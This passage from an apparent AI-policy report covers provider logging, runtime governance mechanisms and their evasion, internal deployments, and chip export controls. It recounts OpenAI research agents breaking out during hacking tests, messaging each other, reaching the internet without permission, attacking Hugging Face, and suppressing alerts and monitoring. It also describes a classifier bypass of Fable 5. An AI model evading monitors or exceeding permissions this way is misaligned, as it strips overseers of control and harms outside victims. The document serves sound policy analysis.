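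Payment firms can see a seller's line of business but not whether anyone consented, so their choices are even less precise. Civitai's first round of bans included fetishes that adults may lawfully depict. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes similar pressure from payment firms on Itch.io, a shop for independent games. In 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non Consensual Porn*, Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, an adult-industry trade group, says nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses it surveyed reported a ban from the payment company Stripe. Meanwhile, Stripe was processing sales for AI platforms that exploited such workers' images. Stabile's group has an interest in the matter, but a firm that judges sellers by category could be expected to make both errors.

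Liability for suppliers raises the same problem. According to TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law*, xAI says the law could cover satire and harmless pictures of shirtless men, and that a business would owe $50 billion if its users made 100,000 forbidden images. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who has no sympathy for xAI, also thinks the law is far too broad. xAI reported moderating over 10 percent more image-editing requests from Minnesota after the law took effect, but nobody outside the company knows how many of those requests were lawful.

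Officials can also use intermediaries to suppress speech that they couldn't ban directly. Techdirt reports that Pam Bondi, then US attorney general, got Apple and Meta to remove apps and groups, and that a court found a First Amendment violation in April 2026. Users would have found the removals much harder to challenge if the request had stayed private.

Some measures would reduce these problems. The EU's exception for systems with adequate safeguards lets a careful company offer an image editor without being liable for every user who gets past its filters. xAI complains that Minnesota's law can hold it liable even when it has safeguards. Asking uploaders for evidence of consent, as Hawkins and colleagues propose, would catch fewer lawful models than a ban on everything sexual. Gorwa and Veale want sites to develop their policies openly. Hugging Face staff discussed GPT-4chan on a public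 page where users could answer them, and the EU's Digital Services Act generally requires hosts to give users reasons for removing content. That law doesn't cover payment firms, so a site whose bank drops it may get no explanation and have no way to appeal.

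## What can be seen once a model is in use?

Hosting sites and payment firms know little about what people do with a model after they download it or pay for it. Whoever runs the model can know much more, because they can record each request and answer. A provider can do this when the model runs on its servers, but no provider sees the requests or answers when a user runs the model on their own machine. A developer may also use a model only inside the company, where staff can watch it closely but outsiders may not know that it exists.

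### What a provider's logs contain

A customer needs an account to use a hosted model. The provider counts the tokens in each request and answer for billing, and can also store the text. Ansari, who archived the main providers' documentation in May 2026, found that OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default to check for abuse. Google's cloud service keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for some models, including Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

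A provider that can log everything doesn't always do so. OpenAI lets approved business customers keep their content out of its abuse logs, and its "zero data retention" option goes further. If a victim complains about one of these customers, or about any customer 40 days later, when the logs have been deleted, investigators may find account and billing records but no record of what the customer asked for.

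The provider can also act on what it sees, for example by slowing a customer's access. Officials can use the same control, as they did when they restricted Fable and Mythos.

When companies build on each other's models, even complete logs give only a partial view. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent that a software firm has adapted from a hosted model. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that nobody in such a chain has all the relevant information. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how the bank will use it, and the bank may never hear of those weaknesses, often because its suppliers treat them as confidential. The developer's log might show the agent ordering a payment, but only the bank could tell whether its customer had agreed to it. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible and also regulate its suppliers,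 according to what each knows and can prevent.

A model running on a home computer produces no log that an outsider can read. Ansari sees rules on chips as the only fallback in that case, but they do little about a single graphics card. Some networks also split one request among strangers' machines in several countries, so each machine handles only a fragment.

### Twenty ways to govern a running model

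Compute thresholds apply to training. Ansari's review, published in September 2026, covers 20 mechanisms that regulators could use once a model is running. Six monitor what a system is doing, for example by counting tokens. Seven verify that such evidence is true, and seven enforce limits, for example by filtering answers. Ansari read the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google closely and Amazon's more lightly. He then rated each mechanism on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative, choosing the more cautious rating when in doubt. A second person independently rated seven of the 20, agreed on five, and was one point more cautious on the other two.

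Fifteen mechanisms got the top rating, including account checks, limits on how fast a customer can send requests, and procedures for shutting off a customer or a model. Two more could be ready within about three years, including running the model in sealed hardware that can prove which model produced an answer. Another two need more research. One of them would prove this mathematically, but that would take far too much computing for a large model. Ansari considers only one mechanism speculative, metering the energy each request uses.

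The top rating means that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, but a regulator may not be able to rely on the result. Reports of capability tests are among the fifteen, for example, but their accuracy depends on the honesty of the company that ran the tests. Several providers also let customers see some of a model's written reasoning, which doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

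Ansari therefore asked who might try to evade each mechanism, and with what resources. The table shows how many of the 20 mechanisms Ansari rated adequate against users, who send the requests, and against operators, who run the model and serve its answers.

| Who is evading | Few resources | Moderate resources | State-level resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Operator | 9 | 2 | 0 |

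Ansari rated 17 mechanisms inadequate and three partly adequate against a state-level operator. A state can run the model in its own data centre, out of reach of any provider's logs, filters or off-switch. Two of the three partly adequate mechanisms rely on cryptography, which a state might defeat by stealing the keys. The third limits how fast customers can send requests. Its rating seems generous, because it depends on the state still needing a commercial platform to reach many users.

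Most of these ratings are one person's judgement, so the exact counts matter less than the pattern, which is plausible. Providers built most of these tools to control their customers, and the tools work much less well when the provider itself misbehaves. A regulator who wants to stop ordinary customers from misusing a hosted chatbot can use many of them, but they don't work on a customer who downloads an open model instead.

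### The privacy cost of reading requests

People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a monitor looking for crime has to go through all of it. Suppose that one request in 100,000 seeks help with a serious crime, and that a filter catches 90 percent of these while wrongly flagging one innocent request in 1,000. Out of 10 million requests, the filter would flag 90 of the 100 criminal ones and about 10,000 innocent ones. Staff reviewing the flags would read about 111 innocent requests for each criminal one. These numbers are invented, but any search for something rare has the same problem.

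Ansari considers this kind of monitoring legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. It is unresolved whether privacy laws, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, would permit enough of it for effective enforcement.

An enforcer can answer some questions without reading users' requests. Token counts show that a customer uses a model heavily without showing what for, and sealed hardware could in principle prove which model answered without exposing the request. But to find out whether someone asked for help with a scam, a person or a program has to read the request. Close monitoring may also lead users who dislike it to switch to a model at home, where an enforcer can't observe them. Some of these users will be criminals, and others will just value their privacy.

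### Models that stay inside the company

Outsiders also can't see how a developer uses its own unreleased model, but a developer has far more power than a person at home. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code or start new training runs. It doesn't attract the user complaints, press coverage and tests by outside researchers that public products do, although it may help to build the next public model.

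Kwon and Casper find three gaps in how laws and bills from 2025 treat such models. One is uncertainty about which models the rules cover. A US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, defined deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment could not apply to internal use. California's current law on frontier models, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act do address internal use. Under both, large developers are expected to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively".

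Lawmakers could instead base duties on what a system does, such as whether it performs work the company relies on, or on something measurable, such as the total compute spent running it. Kwon and Casper observe that the first test is better aimed but depends on what the company tells regulators, while the second is easier to verify but may not track risk.

Another gap arises when a model changes after it has been assessed. A company might assess a model in January, then retrain it a little every day and connect it to new tools. By March the model could be much more capable, even though no single change seemed important enough to report. Under both state laws and the EU's rules, the company largely decides which changes matter.

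The remaining gap is that regulators may have the power to demand details of a model but can't ask about one they have never heard of. New York's law requires large developers to register every two years, which identifies the companies but not their internal systems. Registration adds little for the biggest laboratories, which are already well known, because the missing information is mostly about what they are running.

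### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to a legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents were taking OpenAI's tests of hacking ability, and OpenAI says they broke in while trying to solve them. It also says it had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the model mainly responsible was a research model it used only internally.

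*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the first signs came in late May, when a team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about similar activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to 20 July. OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to cancel some compromised credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

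The agents had left OpenAI's network and broken into a firm that was watching for intruders, so that firm announced the attack before OpenAI, the company responsible, understood its own part in it. The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems, where no outside victim could notice. OpenAI described those break-ins at a security conference on 5 August and in a technical report three weeks later.

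OpenAI had warnings and didn't act on them firmly, so more logging would not have been enough. According to its technical report, the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI seems to have watched its customers' use of AI more effectively than its own experiment. Sabin reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models hacked real systems during testing, so OpenAI may not be unusual.

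California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit relies on the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests in more than 80 incidents, but had told the public about only 27. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has been transparent since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations, but if the figures are right, an official investigation roughly tripled the number of publicly known incidents.

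The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 53 or so undisclosed incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would total about $265,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count misled customers instead, which would make the penalty far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, and those orders could matter more than the penalty.

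### Does the EU's AI Act cover unreleased models?

The intrusion made this a practical question because the model most involved was not on sale anywhere. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that companies can't assume their in-house models fall outside the Act.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market, which seems to exclude internal models. Kwon and Casper describe how the Act may still apply to them. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and under Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. A developer who connects an internal model to tools and company networks has probably built such a system.

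But the same recital exempts a developer's own model if it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Recitals guide how a law is read but don't create duties. A model that writes the code for a public chatbot seems essential to that product, but a company could dispute this.

The Act also excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service. A company would struggle to argue that a model doing its daily programming is only being tested. OpenAI would have a better case for applying the exclusion to the Hugging Face agents, which were taking part in an evaluation. The Act therefore probably covers many models that companies use internally for real work, but its coverage is least certain for experiments like the one that went wrong in July.

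The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, after the intrusion. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the powers apply to any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, and that the Commission can fine a company solely for refusing a request for information.

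The Commission can partly fill the information gap by asking a well-known developer what it is running internally, and can penalize the developer for not answering. Without such a request, it would learn much less. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice to show compliance must submit detailed reports on a model when they put it on the market. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper say, regulators mainly receive a "high-level description" of the company's safety procedures.

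### Duties that bring hidden conduct into view

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter ordinary limit of 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches at any point in a model's life, which appears to go beyond the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

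Such deadlines depend on when a company recognises that it has an incident. If the 15-day rule had applied to the events at OpenAI, a report would have been due on 12 July counting from the alert on 27 June, four days before Hugging Face's announcement. Counting from 20 July, it would have been due on 4 August, when the events were already public knowledge. A duty to report early warnings as well as confirmed incidents would help, but it would also produce many false alarms.

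Both state laws require large developers to send officials confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, even if nothing has gone wrong. The summaries needn't include the underlying test results, and neither law provides an independent way to check them. If a developer has misjudged a model, its summary will be wrong even if it is honest.

Audits and inspections can catch that kind of mistake. US nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial plans and results before they can sell a medicine. The nearest equivalent in the Hugging Face case was a voluntary investigation at OpenAI by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a contractor for the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days on site, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging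 Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Inspectors with legal powers could investigate even if a company refused, but they would need technical skill and secure facilities for handling what the company reveals.

Inspectors would also have to test the monitoring system instead of just reading its output. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October finding that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

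Employees may know about a problem that no document records. Suppose that 50 employees know of a hidden breach and each has a 3 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78 percent. With five employees, it falls to 14 percent. Real employees influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide, but the number of people the law protects probably matters.

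SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across such a risk while doing other work might not qualify. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, with monthly updates on any investigation. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act.

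### Company secrets and private homes

Outsiders can't see an unreleased model in a laboratory or an image model on a student's laptop. But Bentham's objection to looking for evidence at home is much weaker for laboratories, because an inspector there examines business records and doesn't need to set family members against one another. There are also far fewer laboratories than homes, and many employees of each laboratory already know what happens inside it.

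Companies have a legitimate interest in secrecy. Training methods cost a great deal to develop, and a leak could hand them to a competitor or a foreign government. But the harm comes mostly from the information reaching someone who will use it, and the law can forbid inspectors to pass it on. Kwon and Casper point out that other high-risk industries already let regulators verify confidential information in this way. Confidentiality helps much less in a home, because a person loses their privacy when an official reads their messages, even if the official never tells anyone.

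A company that runs hundreds of agents can also harm strangers on a scale that few people with a home computer could match, and it profits from taking the risk. That gives the public a stronger claim to know what safeguards the company has in place.

This argument doesn't justify giving officials access to everything a company holds. A provider's servers contain its customers' conversations as well as records of its own experiments. Requiring a provider to keep logs of agents taking a hacking test and show them to an inspector does little harm to privacy, because the logs contain nothing about anyone's illness or debts. Letting an inspector read customers' requests raises all the problems of surveillance, even if the inspector reads them in an office. Employees' chats with an internal model fall somewhere in between.

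The size of the developer also matters, because a company can be two founders training a small model in someone's home. SB 53 mostly avoids this case by placing its heaviest duties on developers with large revenues.

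## What has the enforcement of export controls on AI shown?

The United States has used export controls to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022, so these controls are one of the few parts of AI law that have been enforced for several years. Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. Placing legal duties on visible things should help with chips if it helps anywhere, because officials can count chips and stop them at a border.

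### How a chip gets past a licence rule

A licence rule forbids sellers to send a listed item to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses, without the government's approval. The rule still applies after the item is sold, so a company in Malaysia that lawfully buys an American chip needs approval before sending it on to China.

Suppose a developer in Shenzhen wants 2,000 chips that it can't legally buy. An associate registers a company in Kuala Lumpur, rents an office and orders servers from a distributor, stating that they are for a Malaysian data centre. The company is a shell buyer, which exists only to put an acceptable name on the order. When the servers arrive, someone repacks them and sends them on to China, a step known as transshipment. Until November 2026 the first shipment generally needed no licence. The papers looked fine until the servers moved again, and by then the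 servers were outside the United States and the distributor had been paid.

Someone can see the servers at every step. The distributor sees a paying customer, American customs officers see a shipment to Malaysia, and port staff in Malaysia see boxes leaving, but none of them can see who will own the chips a month later.

Prosecutors have described both tricks. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a group of cases in Texas. One company owner had already pleaded guilty to smuggling, and prosecutors accused others of using straw buyers and relabelling NVIDIA's chips with the name of an invented company. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. They alleged that the defendants had set out dummy servers for inspectors to count. A chip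 that reports its own location, as described in an earlier section, would be harder to fake than the metal case of a server.

### How many chips got through

The think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for listings of whole servers and 400 for listings of separate cards. These averages implied that about 100,000 H100s were on sale in December 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and two of them can advertise the same chips. Drawing also on other public reporting, CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024.

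A later estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), started from indictments and investigative journalism, which pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch put the true total between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with 90 percent confidence and a median of 660,000. The documented chips alone equal about a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those two sources. At the median estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of all China's compute.

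Trade statistics offer a check on the route from Malaysia to China, because both countries' customs services record the same shipments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so might differences in how the two countries classify a server or record its origin, and Epoch calls the pattern only "consistent with" smuggling. The $3.2 billion difference would buy 80,000 chips, assuming $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server.

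These figures allow a rough guess at the chance of detection. Investigators and journalists have found traces of about 45 percent of the smuggled compute if Epoch's median estimate of the total is right, and about 19 percent if the top of its range is. Both are far above the one-in-10,000 chance in the earlier home-computer example. But the deterrence condition also requires punishing the right person, and a reporter may learn of a shipment a year later, when the chips are running in China and the shell company no longer exists. If a smuggler makes $2 million on a $10 million shipment and risks losing only the goods, a 20 percent chance of seizure would make the trade unprofitable. The threat of prison should deter people even when the chance of being caught is lower, provided American police can reach them.

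Export controls on AI chips are often hard to enforce in China, even when violations can be observed. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, lacks resources and has no jurisdiction inside China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and corporate records to trace three routes by which restricted NVIDIA chips probably reach Chinese users. One route is direct acquisition by universities and research institutions, some of which hardly seem to hide their purchases. American researchers could find these purchases remotely, but BIS can't fine a Chinese university as easily as it can fine a distributor in Texas.

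It is harder to tell whether the controls have failed, because nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without them. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, think they have. They argue that the restrictions pushed China into building cheaper, open models, and that the gap with American developers narrowed. They cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, where Chinese open models went from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. However, traffic on such a service reflects price as much as ability. Smuggled chips may also have helped to train some of those models, in which case the policy's apparent failure is partly due to poor enforcement.

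The policy also changed in January 2026, when BIS began considering case-by-case licences to sell China chips up to NVIDIA's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so Washington could approve more compute than Epoch's median estimate of the total smuggled. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing then discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200, to steer them towards Chinese chips.

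### Licences for five more countries

The rule that BIS issued in November 2026 is meant to catch smuggled chips earlier on their route. Besides the licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies, covered in an earlier section, the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, or to move them within those countries, because of the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster. It exempts qualifying buyers with an American headquarters or parent company, though the exporter must report those sales. The associate in Kuala Lumpur would now have to convince an official who earns no commission on the sale before the servers left. But the official will mostly see documents, and BIS will have many more of them to review.

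Checking ownership is another weak point. BIS keeps a list of foreign companies that exporters may not supply without a licence. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, then suspended the change about six weeks later. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. In the meantime, these restrictions don't apply to a subsidiary that isn't itself listed.

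The November rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive. Huang had acknowledged a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that NVIDIA supplies (Inquisitr, *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips*, 2026). Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. NVIDIA has since reinstated Huang, who testified to the Senate on 3 December. He now believes that people are smuggling computers containing NVIDIA chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Newsweek reported that Huang also said NVIDIA had complied with export controls, and that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

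Both statements can be true, because a seller can obey the law at every sale and still know little about where its products end up. It also has no commercial reason to find out. The problem of gatekeepers who prefer not to know arises even here, where one seller dominates and the product is a physical object.

Renting could be a much larger gap in export controls than smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent, nearly 14 times Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips. Only some of these will ever serve Chinese customers, but none has to go through customs to do so.

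The November rule leaves much of this uncovered. Its limit works out at about 760 H100s, so ten front companies could rent 700 each if ownership checks miss the connection. At the rate used earlier, those 7,000 chips could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 41 days. The rule also appears not to cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, or customers who only pay for answers from a finished American model. The Commerce Department had tried to control that kind of access five months earlier.

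### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive work. It offered Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking.

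Researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass these safeguards by prompting Fable 5. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this claim and Anthropic's account that the technique was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

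On 12 June, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

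Commerce had sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something, with no public notice or chance to comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce had fairly regularly sent such letters to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular Chinese buyers. A seller can check its orders for a named buyer. The Anthropic letter covered everybody except American citizens and lawful permanent residents, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

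The order applied to people inside the United States through the concept of a deemed export. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer there, the law treats this as an export to Canada. Employers can comply with this rule because they already check new employees' papers. A chatbot provider usually has a user's email address, payment card and internet address, which indicate the user's rough location but don't prove citizenship.

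### Is access an export?

The legal dispute is about whether anything left the country. Rozenshtein considers three things Commerce might have meant to control. The model's weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees. The model's answers might count as controlled "technology", which the regulations define as information necessary for developing or using certain items. Code for a cyberattack could meet that definition. Controlling access to the running model has the weakest legal basis, and the letter covered all such access.

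According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the weakness is that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. Fable users get answers to their questions without seeing the weights. BIS's earlier advice that cloud computing falls outside its rules, noted in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), supports the same conclusion. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would hardly be necessary if Commerce already had that power.

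Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation with reverse engineering a program from its object code, the version that machines run. That is possible with effort, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. Distillation also takes an enormous number of requests, which a provider can see in its billing records, so the danger justifies closely watching unusually heavy users much better than it justifies excluding an ordinary foreign user such as a Canadian paralegal.

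The letter's stated grounds were also awkward, because Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, and applied it to the whole world. The November rule avoids most of these difficulties by requiring a licence for the physical chips that go into a foreign data centre. Sending those chips abroad is plainly an export, and the licence gives BIS some control over who may rent them.

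On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, sued to overturn the order. It makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers using Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, its complaint argued that no export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models. Commerce lifted the order a week later, which gave Legion most of what it was asking for.

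### Why Commerce withdrew the order

On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests for coding help more often. The company promised the government early access to important new models, quick warnings about bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

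Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, gives a different reason: the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get comparable abilities elsewhere. Anthropic's own tests support this, though the company has an obvious interest in the result. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. For that task at least, the foreigners whom the order shut out could have used a Chinese model instead.

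### Did the order fail or work?

There is good evidence that the order failed because it depended on a fact that the provider couldn't observe. Commerce wanted to exclude foreigners, and Anthropic could comply only by excluding Americans as well. The exemption of 26 June is a useful comparison because it involved the same provider and model and changed only the test for access. Anthropic now had to check whether an organisation was on an approved list. It could do that, and by 30 June it had restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations.

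Providers can check users' nationality, given time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they need such checks, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). But if a provider with 100 million foreign users checked everyone's passport and wrongly accepted one foreigner in 1,000, it would still be serving 100,000 forbidden users. It would also hold a vast store of identity documents that would attract thieves. And a foreign spy could borrow an American's account.

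One could equally say that the order worked, because the provider was so easy to reach. One letter to one company stopped all use of two models in an evening, without anyone having to search users' computers. Chip controls have achieved nothing like that in four years. A repair and a list of promises followed the order. The order supplied the necessary pressure if Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to act, but on Anthropic's account, a phone call and a copy of the report might have produced the same classifier.

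However, fast compliance doesn't show that the order prevented any harm. Anthropic said it had learned of no bypass that led to a harmful result. It had also required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, which covered all three days of the model's public use. It could presumably have searched that data for anyone who had tried the technique. An order to do so and suspend the accounts responsible would have been based on conduct that the provider could see.

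Commerce seems to have been right to regulate the hosted provider but to have chosen a bad test. A hosted provider can carry out almost any order about things it can see or measure. The dispute ended once the two sides were discussing how often a classifier stops a known technique, a measurable rate that the government's own testers could check. Commerce could have started with that rate, but apparently no law let it suspend a model until the safeguards passed a test, so it used its power over exports. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, likewise blames the lack of a standard process and of proportionate remedies.

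When a government can easily reach a provider, it can also easily single that provider out. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government planned no similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Some observers suspected the controls were punishment, because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of its models. Others thought Anthropic had brought the controls on itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recalls that the company had called the first version of Mythos too dangerous to release broadly. Because Commerce sent its letter in secret and gave few reasons, outsiders had little evidence to decide between these views.

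Customers can respond by moving somewhere that Washington can't reach. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, the day after the shutdown and advertised its borderless access. Training such a model takes much longer than a day, so the order probably affected the advertising more than the release. The more serious, longer-term worry is that foreign companies will switch to open models on their own servers. Another order couldn't cut them off, and American providers would no longer have logs of their requests, which might have revealed misuse.

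American restrictions on AI models and on chips were also inconsistent. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, complained in Schneider (2026), *Emergency Pod*, that Canadians couldn't use the models while loopholes let the chips used to make such models reach China. McGuire supports export controls, and thinks a large lead over China would give the government time to write better rules at home.

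### Closed weights and published weights

The Biden administration had tried a narrower control on models. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added an entry to the export control list, 4E091, for the weights of certain closed models. Transfers of weights were a sensible thing to regulate because they can be observed: a company that copies its most valuable file to a foreign data centre does so deliberately and keeps a record. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation, and did not enforce it. The rule would not have cut off Fable's ordinary users, since they never received the weights.

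*The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule for excluding published weights, and with them most open-source development. The exclusion had a practical reason, because there is no particular shipment for a licence to stop once anyone can download the file.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The record of the chip controls suggests that chips are one of them. Large open models need many chips to train and to run, so requiring a licence to export chips can slow a foreign developer before it publishes a model and limit who can run the model at scale. This effect would be only partial, because some chips get past the controls.

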